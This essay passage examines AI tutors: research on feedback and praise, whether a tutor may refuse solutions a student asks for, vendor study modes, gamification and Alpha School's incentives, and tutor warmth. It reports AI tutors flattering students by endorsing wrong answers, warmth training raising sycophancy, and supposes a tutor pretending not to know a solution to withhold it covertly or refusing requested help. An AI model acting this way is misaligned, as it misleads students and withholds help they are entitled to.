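*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), by the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined several hundred results and found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi suggested that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention to themselves and away from the task. *The power of feedback* (2007), by John Hattie and Helen Timperley, likewise concluded that comments about the work and how to approach it help more than comments about the student as a person.

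Praise can backfire too. Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck reported in 1998 that children they had praised for being clever were less keen to persist after a later failure than children they had praised for effort. A kind tutor would be most tempted to flatter children with low self-esteem, but in 2014 Eddie Brummelman and colleagues found that inflated praise made these children less likely to take on a challenge.

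Kasneci and Kasneci reply that they do not object to warmth, caution or tact. They want a tutor to stay "kind-but-correct", and they fail a reply only if it endorses or substantially blurs the mistake under pressure. This answers most of the objection. The research on feedback supports wording corrections carefully and keeping them about the task, but it doesn't show that students benefit from hearing that a wrong answer is right.

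A good teacher may wait until the next day to address a mistake. EduFrameTrap scores a single message, so it cannot give credit to a tutor that does the same.

It may also be hard to train a model to be both kind and correct. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly, and all five made more errors. In the study's 2025 preprint, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. A developer who makes a tutor warmer therefore needs to retest how it responds to wrong answers from unhappy students. A single message can still be both kind and correct, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply about oxygen shows.

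### An anxious pupil after a failed exam

Suppose Ruth failed a mathematics exam this morning. In the evening she tells her tutor about it, writes 6x + 4 again and begs the tutor not to say she is wrong.

If the tutor tells her that she has basically got it, she might feel better for the evening, but she would make the same mistake in the resit and might then stop believing the tutor's praise. Telling her flatly that she has made this mistake before would be accurate, but it would draw her attention to herself on a day when she probably already feels stupid.

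A kind-but-correct tutor could acknowledge that failing an exam hurts, tell her that 6x is right and the 4 needs another look, and suggest trying x = 1. The original expression then gives 3 × 6 = 18, while hers gives 10. She can see for herself that something is missing, and the conversation stays focused on the bracket.

The objection still has some force if Ruth is too upset to think about brackets, because she is then unlikely to learn from a correction. To postpone the lesson without misleading her, the tutor could tell her that the answer isn't right yet, that one small step will fix it, and that it can wait until tomorrow.

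The conflict is mainly between how the student feels now and what helps her later. Even a careful correction may sting Ruth, and the benefit comes later, when she can expand a bracket in the resit. The conflict is usually small, because the tutor can remove much of the hurt without changing the algebra. It can look bigger when measures of the session disagree. If the vendor asks Ruth to rate the session that evening, flattery may well get the highest score, although it taught her nothing.

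Correcting a student's mistake creates a conflict of values only if the correction would hurt her more than the knowledge would help her, no matter how kindly or when the tutor made it. That could be true of a trivial slip, such as a misspelt word in a poem about her grandmother, and a tutor can leave it alone. If she asks whether the word is right, though, the tutor should tell her, so that she can decide whether to change it.

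## Whether a tutor may refuse what the student asks for

A student who is told by an AI tutor that an answer is wrong can still decide what to do about it, but if the tutor refuses to show the solution, someone else has made that decision. Trials can show how much help teaches students the most, but not whether anyone is entitled to withhold help a student has clearly asked for.

### Two senses of autonomy

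Autonomy can mean making one's own choices now. A tutor respects Ruth's autonomy in this sense by giving her the solution when she asks for it. Autonomy can also mean the ability to think for oneself, which includes working out an answer and noticing when someone else's fluent explanation is wrong. People build this ability slowly, and mostly by using it. A tutor that refuses to give an answer may therefore limit a student's choices now to help her learn to think for herself.

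How much a refusal limits Ruth's choices depends on what else she can do. A human tutor who declines to write a pupil's essay hasn't forced the pupil to do anything, and a company that sells a tutor without an answer button is arguably just selling a different product. If Ruth can open another chatbot, she loses very little when the tutor refuses. It restricts her much more if her school has blocked the alternatives, or if an adult has locked the tutor in a mode she can't leave.

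It also matters whether the tutor refuses openly. If it tells Ruth that it is holding back the solution and why, she can object or ask her father. If it pretends not to know the solution, or keeps replying with questions, she can't tell that someone has decided to withhold it from her.

### The argument for overriding a child

Philosophers who oppose paternalism usually make an exception for children. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), applied his principle of liberty only to people "in the maturity of their faculties". Joel Feinberg justified the exception in a 1980 essay, arguing that children have a right to an open future, which adults hold in trust for them. A young child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but other people can violate her right to choose by closing off the options before she is old enough. Feinberg discussed a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let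 Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. On his view, adults may insist that a child learn to read and do basic mathematics, even if she protests, because this protects her later freedom.

Applied to a tutor that withholds answers, the argument needs five premises:

1. The skill matters to the student's later options.
2. Getting the answer would stop her from acquiring the skill, or weaken it.
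3. She can't yet judge this well for herself.
4. Refusing will work, and nothing milder would work as well.
5. Whoever set the tutor to refuse has the authority to decide for her.

The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every option open. A child who spends time on algebra has less time for the trumpet, and one who tries a little of everything may never become good at anything. The right to an open future is therefore a good reason for a tutor to insist on skills that almost every adult needs, but not to refuse help with every worksheet.

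### Does unrestricted AI use weaken independent thinking?

Most of the research bears on the second premise and concerns cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do thinking that the student would otherwise do. Offloading isn't always harmful. As Favero and colleagues point out, a calculator can free a student's attention for the harder part of a problem. Offloading does harm when the student doesn't use the freed attention, or when the tool does the thinking that the task was meant to exercise.

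The most famous study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The 18 people in each group attended three sessions and had 20 minutes for each essay. The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and used it to estimate how strongly different regions were communicating. These connections were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools.

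After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, and none quoted a sentence correctly. Only two people in each of the other groups had the same trouble. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without help and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues called the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

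The study supports much less than its title suggests. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on* that a design like this needs about 159 participants. The original team may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data, and did not clearly explain how they corrected for chance findings. Weaker connectivity might also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Stanković and colleagues add that the search engine group could quote their essays just as well as the group without tools, which fits poorly with the idea that any delegation builds up debt. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which tests understanding better than quoting does, but the original team did not report the results. A person who pastes in text she didn't write will struggle to quote it, but that is weak evidence of whether she could write the next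 essay herself.

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, studied 117 university students who spent two hours reading and writing an essay in English, their second language. The students then had an hour to revise it with help from ChatGPT, a human writing expert or checklist software, or with no help. ChatGPT could give advice but not write the essay. The ChatGPT group's essays improved by about two points more than the other groups'. The groups did not differ significantly in what they learned about the topic, how well they applied that knowledge to a new topic, or how motivated they were.

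The "laziness" in the title refers to metacognition, or planning and checking one's own thinking. Click and keystroke records showed that ChatGPT users tended to move between the chatbot and their essay, while students with a human expert more often moved between their essay and the reading. But the ChatGPT group did not plan or monitor their work significantly less than students without support, and they looked back at the instructions more often. An hour of revision is also too short to show whether anyone has formed a lazy habit. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) notes that undergraduates who used chatbots often reported less autonomy in their learning, but students who already felt less in control may have turned to chatbots more.

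The 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues are better evidence of an effect on persistence. The two experiments with fractions gave mixed evidence that AI made people give up sooner. The third used the same method to test reading comprehension in 168 American adults. After the AI was removed, the AI group got 76% of the questions right and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% in the control group.

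Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower, and that people who always have help never find out what they can do alone, but they did not test either explanation. They measured persistence immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might disappear within an hour. Participants also received the same pay whether or not they tried, so they had less to lose by skipping a question than a pupil in an exam would.

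Two larger studies suggest that some effects last, though neither assigned students at random. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who had 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimate that students who started using AI scored higher on homework but lower in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance exams. According to Contractor and Reyes, the drop in exam scores was mostly among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as much time on homework as other students scored just as well in the exams.

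The other study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), covers eleven quarters of work on a commercial mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release and compares problems that differ in how easily AI can answer them. *PAUSE* (2026), which puts the dataset at 3.2 million interactions over ten years, reports that students spent much less time on the problems AI could answer most easily and later did worse on supervised questions about what they had retained. A general decline in effort would not explain this well, since it should have affected the other problems too.

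How students use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. Contractor and Reyes, who found that undergraduates learned more with AI, read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the students who used it, 61% only worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work for them. Essays by the 9% were rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's while AI was available, but slightly below them a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. However, that 9% was only a handful of students.

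These studies, like the trials of practice problems, support the second premise mainly when AI does the exercises for the student. None of them shows that using AI damages a person's general ability to think.

### Ruth at 9, 16, 20 and 35

Ruth, who is 9, is learning her times tables and asks the tutor for 7 × 8. All five premises are fairly strong in her case. She will need multiplication for years, a tutor that always answers would remove the practice, and she can't be expected to weigh this up. She probably has no other chatbot to turn to, and her parents and teacher have the authority to decide. But the argument only justifies making her learn multiplication. It doesn't justify deciding for her which table to practise first, or making her continue when she is exhausted.

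Ruth is 16 and has to write a history essay, but she plans to give up history in the summer. She may never need the facts, though being able to build an argument will probably be useful. She can understand the case against having AI write the essay, but she may ignore it the night before the deadline. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) found that students moved from exploring ideas towards extracting answers as assessments approached. The fourth premise is also weak, because Ruth has a phone. Many American teenagers who ran into a school block on AI switched to their own device.

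A milder step than refusing might work about as well. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using an AI tool to learn rather than to get answers. Steering raised later test scores in four of them, including one where written guidance alone raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations. In another experiment, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results. In England, a 16-year-old can consent to her own medical treatment, so a tutor that will never show her a worked solution needs a better justification than her age. The tutor could reasonably ask her to try the problem first, tell her why, and then let her choose.

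When Ruth is 20 and studying economics at university, the third premise is doubtful. The evidence on whether students her age judge AI well is mixed. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had been allowed to use AI estimated that it had raised their later test scores by 3.0 percentage points, close to the actual 3.9. Those who had not been allowed to use it expected a gain of 25.5 points. This suggests that experience makes people's beliefs more accurate. But *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) found that students did not automatically become more responsible users as they advanced through their studies or gained experience with AI.

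But poor judgement is not enough to justify overriding an adult. Feinberg distinguished hard paternalism, which overrides even a fully voluntary choice, from soft paternalism, which intervenes only when a choice may be uninformed or not really voluntary. Soft paternalism would let the tutor warn Ruth that she will probably learn less if she reads the solution first. If she still wants it for her own revision, the tutor should show it to her. Her university can still forbid AI help on graded work to protect employers and other students, who rely on its degrees to show what graduates have learned.

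At 35, Ruth needs a spreadsheet formula for a report due at five o'clock. She may lose some skill by not working it out herself, since offloading affects adults too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a randomised experiment in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. But Ruth has not asked to learn anything, and no one has the authority to make her, so refusing would just be bad service.

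### What parents and teachers may decide

Some refusals aren't paternalistic. A teacher who sets an exercise decides what it is for, and needs to know which pupils can do it alone. If some pupils hand in a chatbot's work, the teacher may move on too soon and leave others behind. The teacher can therefore ask an AI tutor to withhold answers partly for the sake of the rest of the class. Favero and colleagues describe a growing belief, which they call "AI entitlement", that AI help is a rightful part of modern education. Even if students have a right to use AI, that right need not extend to every exercise.

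Parents have wider authority over a child's life than teachers do but know less about the purpose of each exercise. They may know that Ruth is tired, or that her grandmother is in hospital. If the teacher wants ten problems finished and her father wants her in bed by nine, it seems reasonable for him to decide when she stops working and for the teacher to decide whether six problems are enough.

Feinberg's right to an open future also protects children from their parents. A mother who told the tutor to do her nine-year-old's homework to make his marks look better would narrow his future, even if he was delighted.

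The vendor has the weakest claim to decide whether the tutor withholds answers. It doesn't know the student, and it may gain from whichever setting keeps her using the product. But someone has to choose the default for students whose parents and teachers never open the settings, and that is usually the vendor, subject to any government rules on withholding answers.

### Study modes and who can turn them off

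ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes, and mostly let the student decide whether to use them. In ChatGPT's study mode, the chatbot may ask what the student already knows, give hints, explain in steps and check her understanding. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that she can normally leave study mode by deleting the Study label from the message box. It also warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

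Adults have gained more control over study mode since OpenAI launched it in July 2025. Parents could not lock it on at that time, as BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reported. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced Study Hours, a schedule during which new conversations start in study mode. Either the teenager or a parent with a linked account can set the schedule, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The setting is off by default, and parents can't read the conversations. Some universities can also require study mode for ordinary chats.

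Study Hours don't apply to conversations that have already started, to customised versions of ChatGPT or to its project folders, so Ruth, who is 16, could get around them by going back to yesterday's chat. OpenAI also uses a gentler method, a homework reminder that can redirect a teenager to study mode if she seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment.

*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes Google's Guided Learning as explaining concepts gradually and checking understanding with short questions. Students select it as an option in the Gemini app. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and later that year offered it to all Claude users as a style they could turn on or off.

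*TeachLM* (2025) reports an informal test of all three modes in dozens of conversations. The modes often missed what the student was trying to learn, relied on multiple-choice questions and gave away answers. The companies have since replaced the underlying models, so these faults may be less common now.

Evidence on learning outcomes is limited. OpenAI ran a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Some used one of two versions of ChatGPT's study mode, and the rest used online resources without AI. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports that the study mode users scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes no such gain in neuroscience. Since nobody in the comparison group used ordinary ChatGPT, the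 trial can't show whether holding back answers made any difference.

OpenAI has since argued that exam scores are too narrow a measure and helped develop new measures for following students over time. Durham University was suspicious of a company inventing a new measure for its own product. This is a fair warning, but measuring students over a longer period is sensible, and OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* says a randomised trial is under way to validate the measures.

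Google DeepMind (2026) tested Guided Learning in a larger randomised trial, with 1,763 junior secondary pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The trial measured their progress in mathematics over eight weeks. The country's education minister called the results "strong evidence" that carefully designed AI can help improve learning.

### Reliance that a student would endorse on reflection

Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case changes if they have said they want to improve their abilities. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview.

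This standard works well for Ruth at 35, because she would still want the formula after thinking it over. It is harder to apply when she is 9 and has no settled view of her education. Her parents could ask what she will want as an adult, but that will depend partly on how they bring her up. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be at least 18, so a company that builds a tutor for children on Claude has to work out much of how the standard applies to them itself.

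OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes separate principles for users under 18. OpenAI commits to put teenagers' safety first, encourage support from people in the real world, "treat teens like teens", and be open about how the system should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should also avoid encouraging emotional dependence. For schoolwork, OpenAI wants ChatGPT for Teens to guide a student who asks for a quick answer towards the steps she needs.

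OpenAI places an account in the teen version if it estimates that the user is under 18. An adult placed there by mistake has to prove their age to an outside company to get the ordinary version back. A fixed boundary is easy to administer, but the case for overriding a student weakens gradually between 13 and 17 and does not disappear at 18.

Students may be able to do some of this reflection themselves. When Contractor and Reyes asked undergraduates how AI affects learning, most described both a benefit and a harm, and said the result depends on how students use it. A tutor could ask Ruth, who is 16, about this when she has no homework due. She might decide on Sunday that it should hold back solutions until she has made two attempts. If it then refuses her on Wednesday night, it is enforcing her own rule, which is much easier to justify than enforcing a company's. She would still need to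 be able to override the rule, because the tutor can't tell whether she is giving in to temptation or has spent the evening looking after a sick brother.

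## Using rewards and streaks to keep students working

An AI tutor can influence how long Ruth works without refusing her anything. It can give her points, count how many days in a row she has practised, show her where she ranks in her class or send her a reminder at seven o'clock. This is gamification, which adds parts of games to ordinary work. *Examining the effectiveness of gamification as a tool promoting teaching and learning* distinguishes it from game-based learning, in which students play a full game.

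### Engagement and learning

"Engagement" here means how much and how long a student uses a product. Education researchers often use the word more broadly, to include the student's feelings and thinking, so a vendor's engagement figure may not measure what a teacher expects.

High engagement does not guarantee interest, effort or learning. If a student spends an hour guessing at multiple-choice questions while watching television, her engagement is high but she makes little effort. If she then reads a library book about codes because she wants to know how they work, she is interested in mathematics, but the tutor records no engagement. Good teaching can even reduce engagement, since a student who masters fractions in twenty minutes closes the app sooner than one who needs an hour.

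Vendors still have good reasons to watch engagement. Software records it automatically every day, while measuring learning requires testing students without the tutor's help, preferably weeks later. A school deciding whether to renew a contract may have usage data but no good measure of learning. More use helps vendors win renewals, and those that charge for each active student also earn more from it directly. Free products can have a commercial purpose too. 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* cites American court documents in which Google treats schools as a "pipeline of future users".

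If a company tests two versions of every screen in its AI tutor and keeps whichever brings more students back the next day, it will tend to end up with streaks and reminders, whether or not they teach anything. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to manipulate children.

### How points, streaks, rankings and reminders work

Students get points as soon as they answer, but the benefits of learning algebra may be years away. People tend to repeat whatever brings a quick reward, so students tend to do more of whatever the designer awards points for. If every correct answer earns the same number of points, the fastest way to collect them is to choose easy questions.

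A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero after a missed day. A student who stops on day 3 loses little, but one who stops on day 60 loses a two-month record, even though the sixtieth session may teach her no more than the third. The pressure to continue therefore grows with the length of the streak, whether or not she needs more practice. Spreading practice over several days helps memory, so a streak might help her learn. But she can also keep it going by doing one easy exercise just before midnight, and she has to do a session even when she is ill or lose the streak.

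In a ranking, each pupil who moves up pushes another down. In a class of 30, the pupil in second place may work harder as a result, but the pupil in 29th may learn mainly that everyone can see she is behind.

Reminders help a student who meant to practise and forgot. They also interrupt a student who has decided to do something else.

### The argument from practice

The usual defence of rewards and streaks is that students need practice to learn and many won't practise for its own sake, so it helps to give them another reason to work. Alpha School, a chain of American private schools that relies heavily on rewards, makes this case in *4 (Controversial) Motivation Systems that Actually Work*. The school adds that external rewards can lead to inner motivation, because children come to see themselves as people who can do hard things.

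Rewards and streaks can help a student learn by keeping her working, but the result also depends on how much she learns per minute. In an invented example, points raise Ruth's practice from 100 to 130 minutes a week, but she rushes to collect them and learns 25% less per minute. She then learns as much as she used to in 97.5 minutes (130 × 0.75), slightly less than before, although the vendor's chart shows a 30% increase in practice time. If rushing reduced her learning per minute by only 10%, she would learn 17% more than before. The points might also affect how much she practises in the summer, after the tutor has stopped awarding them.

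### What studies of gamification have found

Gamification improves learning on average. Sailer and Homner (2020) combined earlier studies in *The gamification of learning* and reported the results as Hedges' g, an effect size in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.49 | 0.30 to 0.69 | 1,686 |
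| Motivational | 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 2,246 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 | 951 |

The cognitive effect held up when Sailer and Homner looked only at the more rigorous studies, but the effects on motivation and behaviour were less stable. Competition worked particularly well for behavioural outcomes when it was combined with collaboration, which is a reason to prefer team contests to individual rankings. Sailer and Homner could not determine what makes gamification succeed, especially for cognitive outcomes. For example, game elements often provide quick feedback, which might help students even if they don't practise for longer.

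Another meta-analysis, the University of Zurich's *Bai et al. (2020)*, found a similar average effect of 0.504 across 30 interventions. The effect varied with the number of students and the length of the intervention. Some students said they liked the feedback and recognition, while others found gamification useless or said it caused anxiety or jealousy.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular product. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* reports an average effect of 0.654 on schoolchildren's motivation, but about 89% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Small studies may also inflate the averages, because striking results are easier to publish. Among ten studies of medical and health students in *Do games work?*, the smallest study, with 35 learners, had the biggest effect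 (2.45), while the largest study, with 168, had an effect of 0.43.

### What happens when the rewards stop

Rewards may reduce how much people want to do something for its own sake. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett reported an experiment with nursery school children who already enjoyed drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, these children chose to draw less than those who had received no certificate or an unexpected one.

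In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of many such experiments, which typically measured whether people returned to a task in their free time after the rewards ended. Expected tangible rewards tended to make people less likely to return to an interesting task. Praise tended to make them more likely to return, though less reliably in children. According to self-determination theory, the harm occurs because a reward can feel like an attempt at control.

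Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger argued that rewards reduce inner motivation only in narrow, easily avoided conditions, and that rewards can increase people's interest in tasks they find dull. Deci and his colleagues also found no loss of motivation for dull tasks, so the dispute is mainly about activities people already enjoy. A pupil who finds algebra tedious probably has little inner motivation to lose, but a tutor that awards the whole class the same points also risks weakening the motivation of a pupil who does algebra puzzles for fun.

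Researchers have found positive effects of gamification on motivation, but they typically measure motivation while the game elements are in use or soon afterwards, so these results don't establish whether it lasts. A student can be keen on a class with points and lose interest once the points are gone.

Research on paying pupils suggests that the effect depends on what they are paid for. The economist Roland Fryer ran large experiments in American schools. According to Alpha School, pupils read more when he paid them for each book, but paying for higher test scores had no effect. In a later experiment in Houston, pupils mastered many more mathematics objectives when he paid them to do so, but some outcomes he had not paid for improved while others worsened. Isegoria's *Alpha School is doing something remarkable* (2025) quotes a reviewer who would measure both the learning that payments produce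 now and any later loss of motivation, and who expects the balance to differ from child to child.

### Game-like features in British classrooms

5Rights Foundation's *Social media–style design is already in the classroom, new research finds* (2026) gives early findings from research with more than 450 children in 11 British schools and 20 teachers. The research was done by Digital Futures for Children, a joint centre of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation. The children described points, badges, countdown timers, leaderboards and public behaviour scores, some visible to the whole class or school. They said the rankings left them stressed, anxious and afraid that others would see them as "bad". Adverts in free services also interrupted their work.

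These accounts show that rankings distress some children, but not how many, or whether those children would learn less without rankings. 5Rights campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology, so it has a reason to emphasise harms, although it calls the overall findings mixed. *The Impact of EdTech on Children's Learning and Rights* (2026), an LSE conference paper based on consultations with over 300 British children, reports that educational technology can also motivate children and help them stay organised.

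There is little other evidence to weigh against these complaints. Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* reports that the same centre reviewed 56 bodies of research, covering more than 2,100 studies, and found that they concentrated on attainment, with much less on confidence, motivation or attitudes to learning. A vendor can therefore cite many studies of test scores without evidence that its leaderboard is harmless.

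On 3 November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh said the British government was worried that platforms were using gamification to increase screen time, according to Tes' *Schools want assurance on edtech safety, says minister* (2026). A code of practice was already under consideration, and a week later the government proposed safety standards that cover AI tutoring tools.

### Alpha School's targets and rewards

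Alpha School is the best-known attempt to build a whole school around software and rewards. It planned to grow from a dozen campuses to about 50 in 2026, with annual tuition of $45,000 to $75,000, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026). Pupils learn the core subjects from software for about two hours a day and spend the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. The adults, called guides, motivate pupils but do not teach academic subjects.

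Alpha markets its software as an AI tutor but considers motivation "90% of the solution" (Alpha School's *How AI + Incentives Can 10X Learning & Save American Education*). Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce* summarises an essay that found almost no generative AI in the program, which mostly used practice apps common in ordinary schools. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* describes the incentives as at least as important as the technology, and estimates that the academic work takes closer to three hours a day than two.

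Alpha School describes its rewards openly. Pupils have minimum daily targets and must repeat any lesson on which they score below 90%. Those who meet their targets earn workshops, time in a lounge with snacks and games, and "Alpha Bucks", which they can spend on things like AirPods. Guides display progress and rankings, and Alpha says it wants to use "the same psychological drivers that make games addictive". It says it rewards habits, not results, yet on the same page it offers new pupils $100 for every perfect score on the Texas state test. In a separate programme for Ukrainian refugees, children could earn $2.50 a day for completed lessons, and double that for a five-day streak.

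The main reward is finishing early. Unlike a streak, this gives pupils a reason to spend less time on the software, as long as they can meet the target in the time the school promises.

### Reports of pressure on pupils

In October 2025, Wired published an investigation of Alpha. Guides and parents told its reporters that pupils worked late into the night to meet their goals, according to *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026).

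CNN later found records of similar complaints at Alpha's campus in Brownsville, Texas. In *'What if I told you this school had no teachers?'*, Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson describe a 2023 meeting where several parents raised concerns with Alpha employees. Some said their children stayed up late or did extra hours on the apps to improve their numbers, sometimes anxious and in tears. Documents from the 2023–24 school year show complaints from about half a dozen families. One mother said her two daughters met their targets but were behind when she moved them to a public school.

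These records show that parents complained at the time, but not that the targets caused the anxiety or how common it was. Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety, and told CNN that the Brownsville campus then used a "confusing and ineffective" mixture of home and school teaching that it has since replaced. Alpha also says it gave Wired documents that contradicted the article's central claims. It would not show them to The Texas Tribune (2026), saying that some of the strongest evidence involved children's private records.

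Another Brownsville mother told CNN that her three children had thrived. She said her youngest chose to do schoolwork at home because she was excited to learn, and that improvements to the apps had helped reduce stress. This girl would look the same on a usage chart as a child who worked in the evening for fear of missing a target.

### Alpha's results

Alpha says its pupils learn twice as fast as their peers, based on a standardised test that many American schools use. Arshad reports internal data, first published by the New York Times, in which only 42% of pupils met the goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading. Among pupils who started in the lower half nationally in mathematics, 37% met the goal in that subject by winter. A pupil who progressed 1.9 times as fast as expected would still miss the goal, so the data don't show that Alpha's pupils learn little.

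They also don't show that the software or the rewards caused any gains. Families who choose and can afford Alpha differ from other families, and a Stanford researcher told CNN that the school had refused to allow independent research. Results from publicly funded charter schools that used Alpha's model are much weaker. The Texas Tribune compared the company leaders' claims and predictions with state test results.

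| School and measure | Alpha leaders' figure | State test result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Preparatory School, pupils passing | 50% to 60% (claimed) | 21% |
| Arizona charter school, proficient in English | 65% (predicted) | 28% |
| Arizona charter school, proficient in mathematics | 60% (predicted) | 10% |

The pass rate at Texas Preparatory School had been 19% before the partnership, and the school was already at risk of closure. The Arizona results are preliminary. The results from both schools are evidence against assuming that the model will work as well for pupils who start further behind, though neither school is a fair test of the model at its best.

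More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use Alpha's platform, without the prizes that its private pupils can earn. In Houston, the superintendent said pupils had spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities. Longer sessions would count as a success if engagement were the measure, although the model's main promise is to save time. 404 Media's *'Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs'* reports leaked documents in which the company found that faulty AI-generated lesson plans sometimes did "more harm than good". A child rewarded for finishing such a lesson could end up worse off than if she had skipped it.

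### A test for an acceptable incentive

One way to judge an incentive is to ask whether the student would still want it if she understood how it worked, and whether the vendor would still offer it if it gained nothing from extra use. A chart of Ruth's progress on short unaided tests would pass, because it gives her accurate information she can use. So would a reminder at a time she chose. A warning at 10:45 p.m. that she is about to lose her 60-day streak would probably fail. If Ruth understood that one more easy exercise would keep the streak going without improving her algebra, she might well turn the warning off, and a vendor on a fixed fee would have little reason to send it. A weekly goal that she sets herself and can pause when she is ill is more likely to pass.

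A pupil in 29th place gains little from a public ranking and has no reason to agree to it once she sees how it works. A pupil who can meet Alpha's target in two hours has reason to agree to its early finish, but one who has to work until ten at night does not, because the school is taking her free time instead of giving it back.

The test has limits. A seven-year-old can understand that reading earns her a prize and still be unable to judge whether she will read less when the prizes stop. Adults may also push children too hard because they want good results, even if nobody profits from extra use. A school considering streaks could therefore turn them on for a random half of its classes for a term. It could then turn them off and compare the two halves on unaided test scores, how late pupils had been working and how much they still chose to practise.

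## How warm and personal a tutor should be

An AI tutor can also encourage a student to return by seeming to like her. Suppose Ruth, who is 13, opens the tutor after a bad day at school. It might greet her cheerfully, recall that she had trouble with brackets in algebra last week, tell her that it cares about her, or invite her to talk about her day. People may call any of these warmth, but a product can have one without the others, and they differ in how much they help her learn algebra and how much harm they could do.

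Anthropomorphic design, which makes software seem like a person by using a name, a face or the word "I", for example, can strengthen all four. The main worry is that a student will become emotionally dependent on the tutor, relying on it so much for comfort or company that she struggles to do without it or turns to people less.

### A friendly tone

A friendly tone is easy to add and can keep a discouraged student working, which is partly why the teachers supervising LearnLM rewrote some of its messages. Encouragement can also be informative. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), a university student valued the phrase "nice thinking" because it showed they were on the right track.

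Praise loses this value if the tutor gives it to everyone. Vu and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which some students who believed a computer had assessed their essays discounted its praise because they assumed it praised everybody. Kind words can also discourage students. Three of the students in the 2026 experiment lost motivation when the tutor offered to reveal an answer, because they took the offer as a sign that it had no confidence in them.

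The more serious risk is that a warm tutor will agree with a student's mistakes, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. But a developer can test for this without making the tutor curt.

### Remembering the student

A tutor that remembers a student's mistakes can choose better exercises for her. Gorsky and Levin (2025), in *Cognifying Education*, imagine a tutor that also keeps more personal records, combining the student's past homework with data on her sleep and stress and following her emotional patterns over time. They argue that it could notice a decline that a teacher with 30 students would miss, or find that she does better at mathematics in the morning.

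Ruth would give up a lot of privacy for this, and she might not realise how much. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, carried out for the country's online safety regulator. Of those who had used an AI chatbot, 32% had shared personal or potentially sensitive information with it, and 12% had told it secrets.

Storing personal details could also make a tutor harder to leave. If a tutor has stored only Ruth's algebra record and a new one can import it, she would lose nothing by switching. If it has also stored details about her friends and her grandmother, leaving may feel like losing someone. A designer could therefore keep the note "forgets to multiply the second term" and delete "parents are separating" when the session ends. The drawback is that, without the second note, the tutor might give her a cheerful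 word problem about a family holiday the next day.

### Claiming to care

If a tutor tells Ruth it cares about her, its developer has no good grounds for that claim, and she may not believe it. Vu and colleagues tested how much it matters to students whether they think their tutor is a person.

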